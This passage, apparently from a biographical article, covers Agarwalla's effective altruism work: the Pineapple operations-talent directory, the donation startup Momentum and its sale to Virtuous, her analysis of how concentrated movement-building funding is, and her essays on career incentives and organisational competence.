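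Difficulty finding candidates, the problem Pineapple was meant to solve, was among the less common complaints and came up twice. A directory could help fill a vacancy but could do little about a manager who expected staff to always be on call. Agarwalla thought many of the problems came from leadership and culture, which are hard to change, and hoped the post would make future founders aware of them.

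Several commenters blamed the movement's habit of hiring from within. Deena Englander wrote that good operations people were not hard to find outside EA, and that typical members were happier working on the big picture. Jason gave an economic explanation for why charities hire overqualified staff. Suppose a job calls for someone who could earn $80,000 elsewhere. A person with those qualifications and little interest in the cause might accept $76,000. A keen supporter who could earn $100,000 might take a 30% pay cut and accept $70,000. The charity saves money by hiring the more qualified person, who then finds the work beneath them.

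This argument is awkward for a directory of people interested in EA, because the directory may make it easier for employers to hire overqualified supporters. The FAQ took a middle position, advising that small, young organisations need people who share their aims, while larger ones can often hire specialists with little background in EA. That seems sensible, although a small organisation could still hire an outsider for work such as bookkeeping.

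Another commenter, cjcorliss, doubted that such problems could be solved. The commenter wrote that senior managers in private companies also spend much of their time on tedious tasks such as approving expenses, while people in EA respond by writing another 60-page guide to best practice. Pineapple's guides were shorter and mostly helped people decide whether to take a job. They could help applicants avoid a bad employer but did less to encourage employers to improve.

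### After January 2023

The January 2023 update seems to have been the last. At the time, the team had enough money to continue for about six months and was looking for about $10,000 to try small experiments over the following year. It was also testing a new project to produce more placements and promised details later. Agarwalla wanted to advertise the directory more regularly, because promotion had declined after a burst in November. Her list of Forum posts, which runs to September 2023, includes neither a later update nor the guide she had promised for people new to operations jobs.

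In the meantime, High Impact Professionals had launched a larger directory. According to its *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers* (2023), the directory opened in April with about 600 candidates, more than three times as many as Pineapple had in January. Employers could filter candidates by experience, cause and availability, and more than 20 organisations were already using it. It was open to people in all kinds of work, including operations, so employers had less need for a separate list. We don't know whether it drew people away from Pineapple.

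Malikova has since left, and by February 2026 was working on independent projects in development and supply chains. In May 2026 Agarwalla still said on her profile that she ran Pineapple, and asked readers to introduce her to potential assistants and operations staff. But in a Forum comment about a tool for matching candidates to jobs, she suggested trying it on High Impact Professionals' directory and did not mention her own. She does not appear to have announced that Pineapple closed, so it may still exist in some form, but it has had little public activity since early 2023.

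## Momentum, and views on funding, organisations and AI safety careers

Agarwalla did most of her community work alongside paid jobs. In 2021, while living in Singapore, she wrote in a profile that she was "building career capital while doing EA projects on the side". Her profiles list marketing, recruiting and consulting, but not her employers. Momentum's staff page lists the internship at Charity Entrepreneurship and a recent job at a boutique consulting firm.

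The page gives neither her job title nor her starting date. She probably joined Momentum between the 2021 profile, which does not mention it, and October 2022, by which time she had been its operations manager and moved to product. Momentum advertised for a product manager in San Francisco in spring 2022, which may be the job she moved into. According to a later profile, she leads product at Momentum and lives in the Bay Area.

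### What Momentum made

Momentum's founders wanted to raise money for effective charities from people outside EA. *Momentum 2022 updates (we're hiring)* (Fitz and Kagan, 2022) described a venture-backed startup, formerly called Sparrow, that built donation pages and used behavioural science to nudge new donors towards EA charities. Donors could tie recurring gifts to events, for example by funding a carbon offset each time they bought petrol. Because Momentum gave free pages to any charity, effective or not, the benefit to EA depended almost entirely on an online portal that would also suggest effective charities after donors had paid.

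In early 2022, few donors had seen it. Momentum had moved more than $10 million from 40,000 donors, but most of them came from Defeat by Tweet, a campaign in which people gave money to oppose Donald Trump each time he tweeted. About $230,000, or 2% of the total, had gone to charities that Momentum recommended. All of that came from users of an earlier mobile app, which the company had shut down because of low demand.

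Kagan had some evidence that the portal could work. App users mostly kept the charities the app had selected for them. In one small campaign with a technology fund as the default, 93% of donors gave to a group of organisations that included several working on risks from AI and nuclear weapons. But people who download an app for giving may be easier to steer than people who came to support one charity, and Momentum expected a lower share from the portal. Its goal was $1 billion a month for EA causes by 2030, though Kagan put the chance of reaching even $500 million a year at 5%.

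Kagan also saw that a buyer or investor might not share these aims. He thought the solution was to make steering donors part of how the company earned money, and this was one of the main reasons he wanted a product manager from EA. Agarwalla later led product, but the company moved away from the original plan. Larger charities wanted features such as a link to their donor databases, and Momentum turned to making AI software for professional fundraisers.

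Virtuous (2025), which sells fundraising software, announced on 12 August 2025 that it had bought Momentum. By then, according to Virtuous, the product sorted a fundraiser's inbox, drafted emails to donors, planned when to contact them and logged the activity in the charity's database. Some customers reported managing up to five times as many donor relationships, though this figure comes from the seller and does not directly measure money raised. The announcement does not mention guiding donors to effective charities. Helping any charity raise more money may still be useful, but the case for its impact is much weaker than the one Fitz and Kagan had made on the EA Forum.

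It is unclear whether Agarwalla was still at Momentum at the time of the sale. JP Addison, who worked on the Forum, called her a product manager in June 2023, and another version of her profile leaves Momentum out. In a later comment she mentions "years of working with dozens of nonprofit fundraisers", so she probably stayed for at least two. She was disputing the idea that people at ordinary charities care only about good intentions. In her experience, fundraisers cared a lot about effectiveness and differed mainly in not prioritising EA causes. Momentum's original plan had depended on getting donors to prioritise those causes.

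In her Forum profile, Agarwalla writes that she is "exploring new projects", calls herself a generalist builder, and says she wants to improve the supply of talent for the most important problems. Earlier, in June 2023, she wrote that people get much more from committing to one path than from hopping around for too long, but that she struggled to stop wondering about the alternatives. Her remedy was a periodic review, so that committing would feel less final.

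### Who paid for movement building

While at Momentum, Agarwalla said on her profile that she wanted funding for high-impact causes to be more robust and diversified. In June 2023 she tried to measure how concentrated it was by adding up the known grants and donations to EA movement building since 2012, using public records and figures from donors. Some recipients, such as GiveWell and longtermist research institutes, did a lot besides building the movement, so she eventually discounted their funding by 30% to 60%. She left out direct work on causes, so she counted a shared office, for example, but not the AI safety labs renting desks in it.

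Her original total was $245 million. A month later, *Updates to the flow of funding in EA movement building post* (Agarwalla, 2023) raised it to $290 million, after private donors sent her their records and readers pointed out missing organisations. The shares changed as follows.

| Source of funding | June 2023 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, all teams, including money passed through the EA Infrastructure Fund | 66% | 63% |
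| Open Philanthropy's longtermist team, direct grants only | 59.8% | 50.4% |
| FTX Future Fund | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Other donors, mostly individuals | 1.5% | 9.6% |

Open Philanthropy makes grants, mainly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

One donor had warned in the comments that the method would exaggerate growth, because funding became more centralised as it grew and large funders are easier to count. The same problem exaggerates the largest funder's share, and the sixfold rise in the share from other donors suggests that the warning was right. But the main finding still holds. Agarwalla thought the true total was probably between $300 million and $350 million. Open Philanthropy's share would be about 52% even if the total were $350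 million and all the missing money came from other donors.

Counting funders also understates how concentrated the decisions were. In 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund got 83.5% of its money from Open Philanthropy, so a group turned down by one and funded by the other was often still receiving Open Philanthropy's money. The decision-makers overlapped too. Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's early grants to EA community building, was also a trustee of CEA in Britain and ran the Infrastructure Fund until 2018.

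Tracked funding grew from about $20 million in 2020 to $51 million in 2021 and $141 million in 2022. The 2022 figure includes $43 million from the Future Fund, which many recipients were holding in reserve in case FTX's creditors reclaimed it, so less than the full $141 million went into projects.

Local groups had few alternatives. Agarwalla knew of at least four that had received money from private donors, and thought there were very likely fewer than ten. A former organiser of EA Berlin said CEA had withdrawn money it had committed for a paid organiser, leaving the top candidates in a hiring round without a job. A CEA employee replied that CEA had never guaranteed the money and that, with less to spend after FTX, it preferred to fund a new country over another post in Germany. Both thought groups should consider finding more than one funder.

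The data covers where the money came from much better than what it achieved. CEA declined to break down its grants to groups for three of the years, so Agarwalla estimated those figures. When a reader asked what kinds of work the money had paid for, she had no analysis of the main recipients.

Agarwalla also listed her own mistakes. She wished she had given ranges, and she would have delayed the post and asked for more feedback if she had expected so many readers, because "concrete numbers can be sticky". That worry was reasonable, since another Forum writer soon cited her post alongside a claim that Open Philanthropy provided around 70% of movement-building money, which is higher than either of her totals. Her list resembles the GiveWell page of errors that had impressed her as a student. In March 2022 she had also suggested that funders pay grantees to write up what went wrong with their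 projects.

### CEA's two roles

On 8 June 2023, two weeks before the funding post, Agarwalla argued that CEA struggled because it tried both to serve a community and to recruit talent. One reason recruiting might take priority, judging by her figures, is that most of CEA's money until 2021 came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist team. Members who disliked CEA's priorities could complain but had little funding to withhold.

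A commenter linked to an earlier post that made the same point about introductory fellowships. Its author thought organisers should put education before recruitment. Agarwalla had taken the other side in her 2019 guide for student groups, which made shifting students into high-impact careers the main goal.

### Incentives in longtermist careers

By September 2023 Agarwalla was worried about why people chose those careers. *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers* (Agarwalla, 2023) describes incentives that draw people to work on longtermism, especially AI safety, for reasons unrelated to whether longtermism is correct. She was sympathetic to longtermism and was running trials of career support for people starting out in it. As a newcomer she had disliked longtermism partly because of how she felt about its supporters, and now she thought social pressure was pushing others towards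 it.

Some of the incentives were financial. Longtermist jobs paid well for the nonprofit sector, with some early-career salaries less than 30% below those at companies. There were only a handful of funders, so people seeking grants had a reason to adopt the funders' views. Other incentives were social. The best-known EA organisations gave longtermist work the most prestige, and many student organisers had already chosen it, so newcomers heard most about that path from the people they looked up to. The path was also easier to find because, since about 2020, EA groups had created far more courses, fellowships and grants for longtermist careers than for others.

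The argument matters most where mistakes are hard to notice. Someone distributing bed nets can check whether malaria falls, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe decades away gets very little feedback. If money and status lead people to the wrong project, they may not find out for years.

Agarwalla's evidence came mostly from conversations, including a few first- and second-hand accounts of community builders who felt funders were pushing them to recruit longtermists. She had no data on how many people would have chosen differently. The incentives may also be justified, since funders should pay to attract people if AI is an urgent danger and the field is short of them. Agarwalla expected this reply, and had written in an earlier comment that people who expect powerful AI very soon might think nothing else matters.

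Her more persuasive point, which holds even if longtermism is right, is that the same incentives could lead people into worse jobs within a well-chosen cause. Members of EA tended to prefer courses with an EA label to established options elsewhere, such as a master's degree in biodefence or a doctorate in machine learning. One commenter disputed the biosecurity example, arguing that much of the work outside EA is done without a clear idea of which threats it should prevent. If so, joining an EA group is often better, but this is a weaker objection to taking a degree elsewhere first.

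Another commenter, who had chosen to work on biological risks over AI, pointed out that pay within longtermism gave people an incentive to choose AI over other areas, and companies building more capable AI over other organisations. Agarwalla replied that she had meant to include this. The point is important because someone who joins such a company to make AI safer may end up speeding up the technology they are worried about.

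She recommended talking openly about incentives, explaining funding decisions more clearly and helping people more with thinking through their careers. Agarwalla's list of Forum posts includes two from July and October 2023, published under the name ES, that offered help with policy internship applications. They may have been part of her trials. She also doubted the common belief that EA projects could not raise money elsewhere. In April 2023 she had posted an old draft proposing that EA make room for climate projects funded by outside donors, though she no longer fully stood by it.

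### The case for organisations

On 16 August 2025, four days after the announcement of Momentum's sale, Agarwalla posted what she called a core disagreement with much EA and rationalist thinking. She thought people in these circles paid too much attention to individual achievement and too little to groups, including how a group's norms and power relations change its members. She had reposted a similar criticism in August 2023, as part of a set of anonymous criticisms of EA from 2017. It complained that there were many articles about personal productivity but none about making groups more effective.

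She gave several causes. People in EA distrusted management and bureaucracy, knew little of the "fuzzier" social sciences and preferred working things out from scratch to following ordinary good practice. They also often discussed how a few individuals achieve far more than everyone else, but rarely asked whether the same was true of organisations. She thought this had improved since 2017, and that the biggest shock had been the FTX collapse and the scandals that followed.

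Agarwalla argued that one person can solve very few problems alone. Even a brilliant technical founder needs a team that can produce good work reliably and at scale. She called this ability organisational competence, meaning an organisation's collective skills and knowledge. EA attracted young academics, researchers and engineers, and being good at those jobs does not make someone a good manager. She saw a shortage of experienced non-technical people who could found or run an organisation and wanted to work on EA's priorities. She also blamed existing founders, who often failed to see the strategic value of senior operations staff, or hired them and then would not share control.

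A commenter called Peter had seen many strong people struggle to find any role, and questioned the shortage. Agarwalla asked for details and described the person she had in mind as a resourceful and decisive manager who sets up systems only when they help and can move between strategy and detailed work. Peter could think of several people interested in AI safety who probably fitted, including founders and people with years of experience in operations, consulting or running events. Some had families or wanted to stay in Europe, but Peter did not recall them being very constrained.

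The exchange ended there, and both may have been right. Someone with years of experience may still be unable to run an organisation, so there may be many good applicants but few at the level Agarwalla wanted. But if founders undervalue senior operators, as she argued, they will also overlook some who apply, and finding more candidates would not help much. Pineapple, too, had listed far more candidates than employers hired.

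Chris Leong objected to her point about control, arguing that whether a founder should share it depends on the circumstances. Leong would usually rather see an organisation fail than compromise its mission. Agarwalla replied that by success she meant achieving the organisation's own stated goals. This removes the disagreement about aims, but in practice founders and managers often disagree about which compromises serve the mission. At Momentum, for example, staff found a product that charities would pay for, and in the process the company seems to have lost most of its original purpose. There is no public account of who made those decisions or whether Agarwalla agreed with them.

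The commenter tylermjohn raised a different difficulty. EA had put a great deal of effort into community building, which seems to place the success of the whole above that of any individual. Agarwalla asked how this worked in practice. She agreed that members of EA were unusually willing to help one another but saw no obvious implications. The commenter accepted her concrete points and replied that this was only in tension with her diagnosis. The tension is smaller than it looks, because much of the spending on community went towards finding talented individuals.

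The same commenter suggested that organisations, like people, can have compounding returns. Agarwalla had not considered this, but thought of charities connected to AIM (formerly Charity Entrepreneurship), where one organisation had helped start another. When Mo Putera noted that 80,000 Hours had argued against single-player thinking since at least 2016, Agarwalla said she could cite three or four similar articles, but that they felt like "a bandaid" on principles that had not changed.

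Charlie Guthmann defended working things out from scratch, arguing that many breakthroughs come from people deluded enough to try what a sensible person would assume someone had already done. His argument is fair for research but less convincing for hiring or managing staff, where thousands of organisations have already made the obvious mistakes.

### AI safety

Agarwalla's public comments on AI safety are about people and institutions. Her profiles list no job at an AI safety organisation, and her posts take no position on the technical problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. In the 2023 essay she estimated that 80% to 90% of longtermist funding went to reducing existential risks, and that AI safety received at least 40% to 70% of that. She also thought mentors were harder to find in AI safety than in older fields, so newcomers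 to the best-funded cause could still get little guidance.

She has also commented on how the Forum labels posts about the field. She noticed that an opinion piece arguing that the AI safety pipeline had too many researchers carried the "community" label, while a post by an Open Philanthropy grantmaker calling for more field-building did not. Both were about how many people the field should recruit. Her objection is understandable, because a reader could take the label to mean that only the criticism was a matter of community politics, but two posts are not enough to establish a bias.
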